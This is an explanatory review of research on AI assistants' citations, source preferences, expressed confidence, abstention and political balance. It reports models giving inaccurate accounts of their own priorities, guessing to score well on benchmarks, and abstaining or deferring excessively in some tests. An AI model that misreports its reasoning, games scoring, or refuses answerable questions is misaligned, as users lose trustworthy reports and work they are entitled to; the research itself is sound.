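Searching first doesn't guarantee that every sentence comes from the search results. Amani and colleagues split answers into separate claims and compared each one with the pages the system had found. Only 30 to 46 percent of claims were supported by the citation right after them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent matched search results that the answer never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent matched nothing in the search results and probably came from the model's memory, though they read as fluently as the rest. These claims were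 the least accurate, with an average score of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims in ChatGPT's answers that the adjacent citation supported.

### Why "reputable" is hard to impose

When the policy analyst asks an AI to "cite reputable sources", the sources it cites depend on its search tool. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Language also affects which sources chatbots cite. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

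The most relevant sources also aren't always the most authoritative. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references that nine assistants gave in July 2025. Mistral's references had the second-highest relevance score, 3.48 out of 4, but the lowest authority score, 2.36.

#### Preferences between sources

When sources disagree, models tend to favour some types of source over others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured this by giving 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, newspapers and government agencies were all fictional, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. Each model chose between the two values twice, first with no sources named and then with a source named for each table.

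A model's preference for a source is the change in the probability it gives an answer when the sources are named. Suppose a model is choosing between two dates. It gives one a probability of 0.50 when no sources are named, and 0.65 when that date comes from a government agency and the other from a private individual. Its preference for the agency is then 0.15. Across 7,440 conflicts, models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both types of institution to both types of individual.

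This ranking is sensible for a birth date or a housing statistic, but less so for whether a city's rent control policy has worked, because the city's own press release is also a government source. The ranking also does not always hold. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference, which is a problem on the web, where many sites copy the same text.

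*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets. For each of 3,855 news events, a model had to choose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to change this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

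Prompting worked better in another of their experiments, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent when told to focus on price. The model can compare prices, but "do not be biased" and "reputable" don't specify what to look for. "Published in a peer-reviewed journal since 2024" is more like a price, so it should work better, though even when told to focus on price, the model missed the cheapest offer 30 percent of the time.

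Both studies used small or older models, and current models may follow such instructions more closely. But Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, so more capable models may still have them.

#### Asking the model to check the evidence

The analyst could instead ask the model to judge the evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with simulated workplace conversations in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics.

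In one case, the source gave a rate of about 75 percent from a sample of 2,400, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that reflects the uncertainty of a limited sample) only 0.06 percentage points wide. The standard formula, 2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400), gives a width of about 3.5 points, so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow. All six models identified this flaw at least 95 percent of the time when they reviewed such a claim alone, but they were much worse at spotting a subtler flaw in a marketing example.

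Pradhan and Goley measured the dissenting source's influence as (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others). A score of 0 means the model matched the others' average, and 1 means it matched the dissenter's estimate. In one conversation, the others averaged about 82 percent and the dissenter said 49 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was "suspiciously tight" but still settled on 52 to 55 percent, which gives a score of 0.82 to 0.91. Overall, adding impossible statistics to a source increased its influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did.

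They then gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to make. The table shows the dissenter's influence before and after.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
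| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

The checklist improved discernment somewhat, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced "blanket skepticism" instead of discernment. That describes Sonnet fairly well, because its trust in valid evidence also fell substantially. But GPT-5.4 discounted the impossible statistics and barely changed its treatment of the valid ones, while OLMo's and Qwen's trust in both rose.

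A simpler instruction, to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, fits their conclusion better. It reduced GPT-5.4's score by 0.19 for impossible statistics and 0.15 for valid ones. This is also closer to what a user could write, because the checklist required knowing the flaws in advance. (Pradhan and Goley use "epistemic alignment" for whether a model bases its trust on the quality of evidence and not on how the evidence looks, so their term doesn't refer to users' preferences.)

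### What citations do to readers

In a randomized experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 U.S. adults, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that reference links increased trust in AI search answers, and that invented or broken links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect varied by topic. It was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, including one about inflation, but not for those about healthcare or vaccines. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, likewise found that naming sources increased trust in factual or technical answers, but that people largely ignored the sources when a question was subjective.

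Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask their own questions and rate the answers. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations were no better than one. Some people saw random citations taken from other participants' questions. According to the paper's abstract, even these increased trust, but the evidence in the main text is weaker. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers was limited to random citations that people had checked, and it found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). People who check citations may already be more suspicious, so the comparison doesn't show how random citations affect everyone else. Li and Aral's larger experiment is better evidence that bad links can raise trust.

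Other experiments found that citations helped people judge answers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations in a data-analysis chatbot opened a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with people given no explanation, people with these citations rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. One likely reason the results differ is how easily people could see the evidence. Reading a window beside the claim takes a few seconds, while reading a linked medical paper may take an hour.

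#### How often people open the links

Most people don't open the sources they're given. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 U.S. adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably for quick facts that didn't seem worth checking.

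But checking was uncommon even when people had a reason to do it. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students clicked on references most often in ChatGPT, at a rate of only about 12 percent. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations in 9.8 percent of the answers that had them, and "checking" meant only hovering over a citation to see its address.

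The people who most need to check may be the least likely to do so. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more made less use of the underlying evidence. The correlation was modest (r = −0.29), so trust explained about 8 percent of the variation in evidence use. Links can still encourage some checking. In Li and Aral's experiment, people clicked more and spent longer on AI answers that included links.

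The medical researcher can learn a lot from checking a few citations at random. If 40 percent of the citations in a long answer are bad, checking three will reveal at least one bad one about 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). If only 10 percent are bad, the chance is about 27 percent. Three good citations are therefore some evidence that the answer isn't badly sourced throughout, but the researcher would still need to check any other citation that a treatment decision depends on.

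## What happens when a user asks how sure the AI is?

Suppose the patient asks whether inflammation explains their raised ferritin and adds, "How sure are you?" The assistant replies, "I'm fairly confident." The exchange involves three kinds of confidence: the model's internal confidence, the confidence its words express, and the confidence the patient takes from them. These can differ from one another and from the chance that the answer is right.

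### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

The last column of the table gives invented figures for the patient's case.

| Confidence | What it is | One way to measure it | The patient's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | How strongly the model's probabilities favour the answer | Generate many answers and count how often they agree | 60 of 100 answers blame inflammation |
| Expressed | How sure the wording sounds | Score how decisive the wording is | "Fairly confident" scores 80 percent |
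| Perceived | How likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right | Ask the reader for a percentage | The patient says 90 percent |

Researchers can also estimate a model's internal confidence by averaging the log-probabilities it gave to the pieces of its answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that this average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Another method is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability it gives to "yes".

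These measures give some indication of accuracy, but a model can be consistently wrong. Models can reproduce common human misconceptions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a random guess. A model that had learned a popular myth about ferritin might repeat it in all 100 answers.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measured the gap between a model's internal confidence and how decisively it words its answers. They found that the models of the time conveyed their uncertainty poorly. By this measure, the gap in the patient's case is 20 percentage points. A flat "It's inflammation" would widen it to 40 points, and hedging too much would also count as a failure.

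The problem persisted in later models. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) report that even strong models gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but usually either didn't hedge or hedged in ways that did not reflect the variation. They added suitable hedges to a model's own answers and trained the model on the result. This made its wording reflect its uncertainty more faithfully without changing which answers it tended to give.

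A model can report its confidence faithfully and still be poorly calibrated. If its internal confidence in an answer to the patient is 60 percent and its wording conveys that, the wording is faithful even if such answers are right only 40 percent of the time. *MetaFaith* (2025) therefore compares a model's internal confidence with both its wording and its accuracy.

The patient also has to interpret the AI's words. Kejriwal (2026), in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, argues that people interpret a model's hedge as a degree of belief, as they would a person's, although it is language shaped by preference training. Kejriwal concludes that humans and machines communicate uncertainty in "fundamentally incompatible ways". This seems too strong, because an evaluator can test whether hedges match how often the claims are true, whatever produced the hedges. If claims marked "probably"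 proved true about 70 percent of the time on questions like the patient's, the word would be useful, just as a rain forecast is useful to people who don't know how it was made.

### How training can discourage hedging

If raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, preference training makes a model more likely to use confident wording. AI models that stand in for human raters can have the same bias. *Controllable Epistemic Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Srivarshinee, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found AI evaluators were systematically biased against answers expressing uncertainty.

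*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared four small open models before and after preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of right answers, rose in all four models. The average rise was 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single adjustment removed nearly all of the difference in calibration, so training seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. But the trained models did better on a separate test that penalised wrong answers.

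Benchmarks give developers another reason to discourage models from declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scale may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

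*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 percent and o4-mini 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable because it abstained more often.

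### A stated threshold

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues proposes putting the scoring rule in the question. The prompt names a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

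Pettigrew's formula sets the minimum probability for believing a claim at W/(R + W). If a right answer earns R = 1 point and a wrong one loses W = t/(1 − t) points, that minimum is t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above t, worse when it is below t, and equally good when it equals t. A user could set the trade-off between error and ignorance by choosing t.

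Suppose a well-calibrated model is asked ten questions, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences for the questions it answers. In the table, the model answers when there is a tie.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
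| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.45 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 5.95 | 2.05 |
| 0.85 | 5.67 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 prevents about 1.8 errors but also loses 3.2 right answers. That could be worthwhile for the patient, who may act on an answer without checking it, but it would not be for the policy analyst, who is collecting leads to check later.

The benefit depends on calibration. Suppose the model is overconfident, and each answer's real chance of being right is 15 percentage points lower than the model's confidence in it. At a threshold of 0.85, the model would still answer three questions, but the expected number of errors would rise from 0.25 to 0.70. Its average total would fall from 1.33 to −1.67, so it would do better by never answering.

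The rule is designed for short questions with one right answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that besides being right, being wrong or saying "I don't know", an assistant can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. An explanation of raised ferritin also contains many claims.

### Do models follow a threshold?

The 2026 paper tested the rule on four leading models of the time. Kalai and colleagues asked the SimpleQA questions with and without stating the rule, then scored the answers with a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. They also tried a consistency check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question.

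| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time.

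The consistency check also worked without a stated rule. The published scores imply that it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of questions, while right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. The patient could do something similar by asking the question again in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the patient has good reason to doubt them, but they could match and still both be wrong.

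A negative score doesn't show whether a model misjudged its chances or ignored the threshold. Moon tried to separate these explanations using 12 versions of small open models. Some prompts included only the threshold rule, while others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
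|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line made a large difference, but changing the threshold made almost none. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less at 0.9 than at 0.5. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40 percent of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one.

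Moon then gave each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold, and asked whether to answer or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate the probability itself. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

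Leading models are much larger and did respond to the threshold in tests by Kalai and colleagues, so Moon's figures should not be applied to them directly. The figures still show that frequent abstention is poor evidence that a model is following a threshold. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions at a threshold of only 10 percent. Telling a model "you may say you don't know" could matter more than the percentage the user sets.

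#### Stating the costs of mistakes

A patient may find it easier to say which mistake would be worse than to choose a threshold. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research tested instructions that told models which mistake was worse. They used medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In each case, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

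To see how penalties determine the choice, suppose that wrongly diagnosing an iron disorder carries a penalty of 1, missing one carries a penalty of 4, and deferring carries a penalty of 0.4. If the disorder has probability p, the average penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. The choice with the lowest average penalty is to rule it out when p is below 0.1, diagnose it when p is above 0.6, and defer in between. At a probability of 20 percent, the model should defer.

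Yamin and colleagues asked each model separately for a probability and a decision. They then estimated which costs would best explain the model's decisions, a method economists call revealed preference. When the prompt specified costs, the estimated costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. The estimates moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 25 percent with minimal effort.

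Asking the models about their priorities was also unreliable. The general priorities they reported matched only 24 to 58 percent of their decisions, compared with 61 to 82 percent for priorities estimated from their behaviour. A patient who asks, "Are you being careful not to miss anything?" may therefore get an answer that doesn't describe how the model is deciding.

Several models almost always deferred when the prompt contained only the clinical facts, but became more decisive when it also included a probability, even one they had produced themselves. Asking for a percentage could therefore affect the advice as well as how the assistant presents it.

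#### Enforcing the threshold

Software can apply a threshold without relying on the model to follow one. In one of Moon's tests, the model always produced an answer and then judged whether it was correct. The software used questions with known answers to convert that judgment into a probability, and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it kept answers to 46 percent of the questions, and 71 percent of those answers were right. At 0.75, it kept 17 percent, of which 82 percent were right, and at 0.9, it kept 4 percent, of which 89 percent were right.

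This is much closer to what a user would expect from a confidence slider, but the conversion has to be fitted to the kind of question being asked. When Moon fitted it on one set of general-knowledge questions and used it on another, the system did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had never answered. A company would need to fit the conversion on medical questions with known answers before it could offer the patient a reliable setting.

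Training can also help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first success in training a single model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target stated in the prompt. The method varies the target on a schedule during training so that the model learns to adjust its behavior to the target.

However, trained caution can be fragile. Moon trained a small model to abstain and then added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions it answered rose from 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Many people ask for brevity in their custom instructions, so developers would need to test a confidence setting together with such requests.

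### How often models guess by default

A model has a default tendency to answer or abstain, even when nobody states a confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Google's Gemma 27B normally answered unless its confidence was below about 39 percent. A user who wanted to avoid errors would probably choose a much higher threshold.

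The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it could not answer correctly. Rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Month | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |
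| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |

A model with a high rate can still know a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the accuracy part of the test. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong.

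An invented example shows why both measures matter. Model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other 40, which gives about 24 wrong answers. Model B answers 40 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the other 60, which gives about 2 wrong answers. A is better for someone who wants as many right answers as possible. But if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3, A scores about −11 and B about 33. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.94 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.49, so the choice between them depends on how much the user minds mistakes.

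Companies therefore largely make this choice for their users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's higher overall score to fewer hallucinations. The overall index that the firm released in October 2026 gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to avoiding hallucinations. This gives developers some incentive to reduce guessing, which a test of accuracy alone would not. But the weights reflect the firm's priorities, which may differ from the patient's.

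Even when models are allowed to abstain, they differ in how often they do. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. Depending on the model, they made up an answer between 0.5 and 92 percent of the time. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the best result, slightly ahead of the full GPT-5, so the largest model isn't always the most likely to abstain.

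### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated model can leave readers with the wrong level of confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in answers from three models with the models' own confidence, and measured two gaps. The calibration gap is how much further people's confidence was from actual accuracy than the model's was. The discrimination gap is how much worse people were than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

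Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence. People made better judgments than with the models' ordinary explanations, though their confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models'. This is good evidence that hedges help when they vary with the model's confidence. A standing instruction to "always express uncertainty" would not have that benefit if the model added the same "probably" to every claim.

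The comparison covered only different kinds of wording, so it doesn't show whether a percentage would work better. A percentage avoids the ambiguity of "probably", and so would a fixed vocabulary that gave each phrase a stated range. But a precise figure can still be uninformative. When Moon asked small models for percentages, nearly all the figures were close to the maximum. The models were also only about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

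The patient may get more from the reason for the uncertainty than from "I'm 80 percent sure," which doesn't help them decide what to do next. If the AI says "Inflammation is likely, but you haven't had a transferrin saturation test, which could point to an iron disorder," the patient has something to discuss with a doctor. The policy analyst also needs to know whether an answer is uncertain because good studies disagree or because hardly anyone has studied the question. The council should probably hear about a disagreement, while more searching might help if there is little research.

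These advantages are plausible, but there is still little evidence that explanations help more than numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty in fact-checking, with an evaluation by people. It distinguishes whether an explanation makes sense to people, helps them achieve their goal, and reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation that people find clear could fail on the other two. A direct test would give some people a percentage and others an explanation of the same uncertainty, then compare how often each group accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

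In the study by Yamin and colleagues, models described their own priorities poorly, which is a reason for caution about their explanations of why they are unsure. Explanations that refer to outside evidence are safer because the reader can check them. The patient can check whether the lab report includes transferrin saturation, but has no similar way to check a model's claim to be 80 percent sure.

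## What happens when a user asks for a balanced answer?

A request for balance can mean at least four things: equal space for each side, space in proportion to each view's support in reliable sources, a mention of every reasonable view, or space in proportion to how many people hold each view. These rules can produce very different answers to the same question. If the policy analyst asks for a "balanced" briefing on rent control, they may be unable to tell from the answer which rule the model followed.

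### Four meanings of balance

Televised debates give each side equal time, while Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy calls for due weight, which means giving each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources.

The other two meanings come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). An answer has Overton pluralism if it includes every reasonable view. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, which can only be seen across many replies.

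Sorensen and colleagues also describe steerable pluralism, in which a model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has chosen. An analyst who asks for the tenants' case is steering the model and expects a one-sided answer. (Whether an assistant should always agree to that is a separate question.)

#### One question, four answers

Suppose the analyst asks whether rent caps reduce home building. View A is that they do, and view B is that they don't. In this invented example, 90 percent of economists and 50 percent of the public hold A, and the rest of each group hold B. Reliable sources divide as economists do. The answer has room for ten sentences.

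| Rule | What the model would write | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Five sentences for A and five for B | The evidence favours one side |
| Due weight | Nine sentences for A and one for B | The experts share a mistake, or the question is about values |
| Overton pluralism | Both views, at any length | The reader can't tell which view has more support |
| Distributional pluralism, matched to the public | A alone in half of all answers, B alone in the other half | The reader sees only one answer |

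The equal-space answer is an example of false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. It treats a factual question as a matter of opinion. Equal space would be more suitable if the analyst asked whether the city *should* cap rents. The answer depends partly on how to weigh current tenants' security against future tenants' prospects, and economists have no special authority over that choice. A due-weight answer to that question could present economists' priorities as findings. A good briefing would probably separate the two questions, using due weight for the factual one and equal space for the other.

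Under the Overton rule, B qualifies just by being popular, even if the evidence for it is weak. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can produce false balance, and they suggest stating the support for each view. The analyst would learn more from "Nine in ten economists think rent caps reduce construction, but half the public disagrees" than from any division of the ten sentences. They add that models at the time reported such support poorly.

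Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it gives the analyst one of the two views at random. The designer must also choose which population to match, since matching economists would produce A in 90 percent of answers. A designer could instead apply the same proportions within one answer. If the public were evenly split, each view would get five sentences, the same as with equal space. If public support for A rose to 70 percent, A would get seven sentences and the other view three, even though the evidence had not changed.

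### Tests of how many views an answer covers

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test of Overton pluralism on a survey of 1,208 people in the United States. Each person wrote their view on three of 60 questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

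The main score is the share of viewpoints covered, so a rare view counts as much as a common one. A second score weights each view by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the survey found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the most common (held by about 61 percent of participants) and another held by about 5 percent, would get a main score of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted score of about 0.66.

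The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.39 on the main measure and 0.48 on the weighted one. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524 on the weighted measure, higher than all but one of the models. This may be because people in a large group disagree about whether an answer represents them.

The score depends on whether people feel represented, so expert opinion doesn't directly affect it. On rent caps, an answer with one sentence for B might fail to satisfy B's supporters and score 0.5, while the five-and-five answer might score 1. Poole-Dayan and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that factual recall could not settle, so the analyst's question about construction would not have suited the test.

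*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the window a benchmark measures depends on who judges which views are reasonable. A high score based on Americans' judgments would not show that an answer covers the usual positions in a German housing debate.

An answer can also appear to cover more views than it does. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments. Five bullet points on rent control might therefore contain only three views, two of them stated twice.

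Tests of distributional pluralism compare a model's answer probabilities with survey results. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8 percent of the question-and-country pairs from one international opinion dataset, no answer had more than 60 percent support. When simply asked the questions, models still put too much probability on a single option. That would be a serious flaw in a simulated opinion poll, but a smaller one in a briefing that describes several views.

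#### When the user reveals an opinion

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's free-form responses into separate claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Coverage fell systematically when the model had information about the user's beliefs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can therefore represent every view across all its users while telling each user what they already think. An analyst who wants the full range of views should probably avoid stating their own when asking.

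Users' doubt about science seems to have a different effect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether models retreat from a scientific consensus when users express it, and found that they did not adopt false balance. But some models held their position only by accident, and their resistance did not carry over reliably to later turns or other subjects.

### Tests of political even-handedness

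Instead, AI companies mostly test whether a model treats political opponents alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from strongly worded liberal to strongly worded conservative. A grading model checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

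In this test, balance means that the facts, reasoning and coverage stay the same however loaded the question is. One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. This allows for due weight, but someone still has to decide which views are legitimate. If the grader classed view B as legitimate, it could penalise an answer that gave only view A.

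OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect on objectivity. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The test also leaves out web search, so it can't detect a slant in the sources a model retrieves.

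Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as a request for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and a request for one defending a Republican policy. The main score measures whether the model answers both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Two other scores measure how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

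| Model | Even-handed | Mentions opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Even-handedness here means equal treatment across two conversations, not balance within one answer, so a model that writes two completely one-sided essays can get full marks. The grader also expects similar evidence for both sides, which is a problem when the evidence favors one of them. If more studies support A than B, an honest model asked to argue for each in turn would have more to cite for A, and the grader could mark it down for citing them. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

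#### Newer tests

A model that hedges every political answer can pass such tests by treating both sides alike, but its answers aren't useful. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistent framing and helpfulness separately. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent on framing and 76.3 percent on helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 and 72.8 percent. In the paper's leading example, a model wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

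Training on about 500 prompts for each goal raised the scores of a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.9 to 61.5 percent on framing and from 51.6 to 95.1 percent on helpfulness. The helpfulness measure is misleadingly called "Helpfulness Consistency". It averages the scores of individual answers, so a model that fully helped one side and half helped the other would score the same as one that gave both sides three-quarters of the help. The framing score depends on which subjects are paired, such as Obama with Reagan or socialism with capitalism, and identical treatment may be the wrong standard if the two subjects differ in ways that matter.

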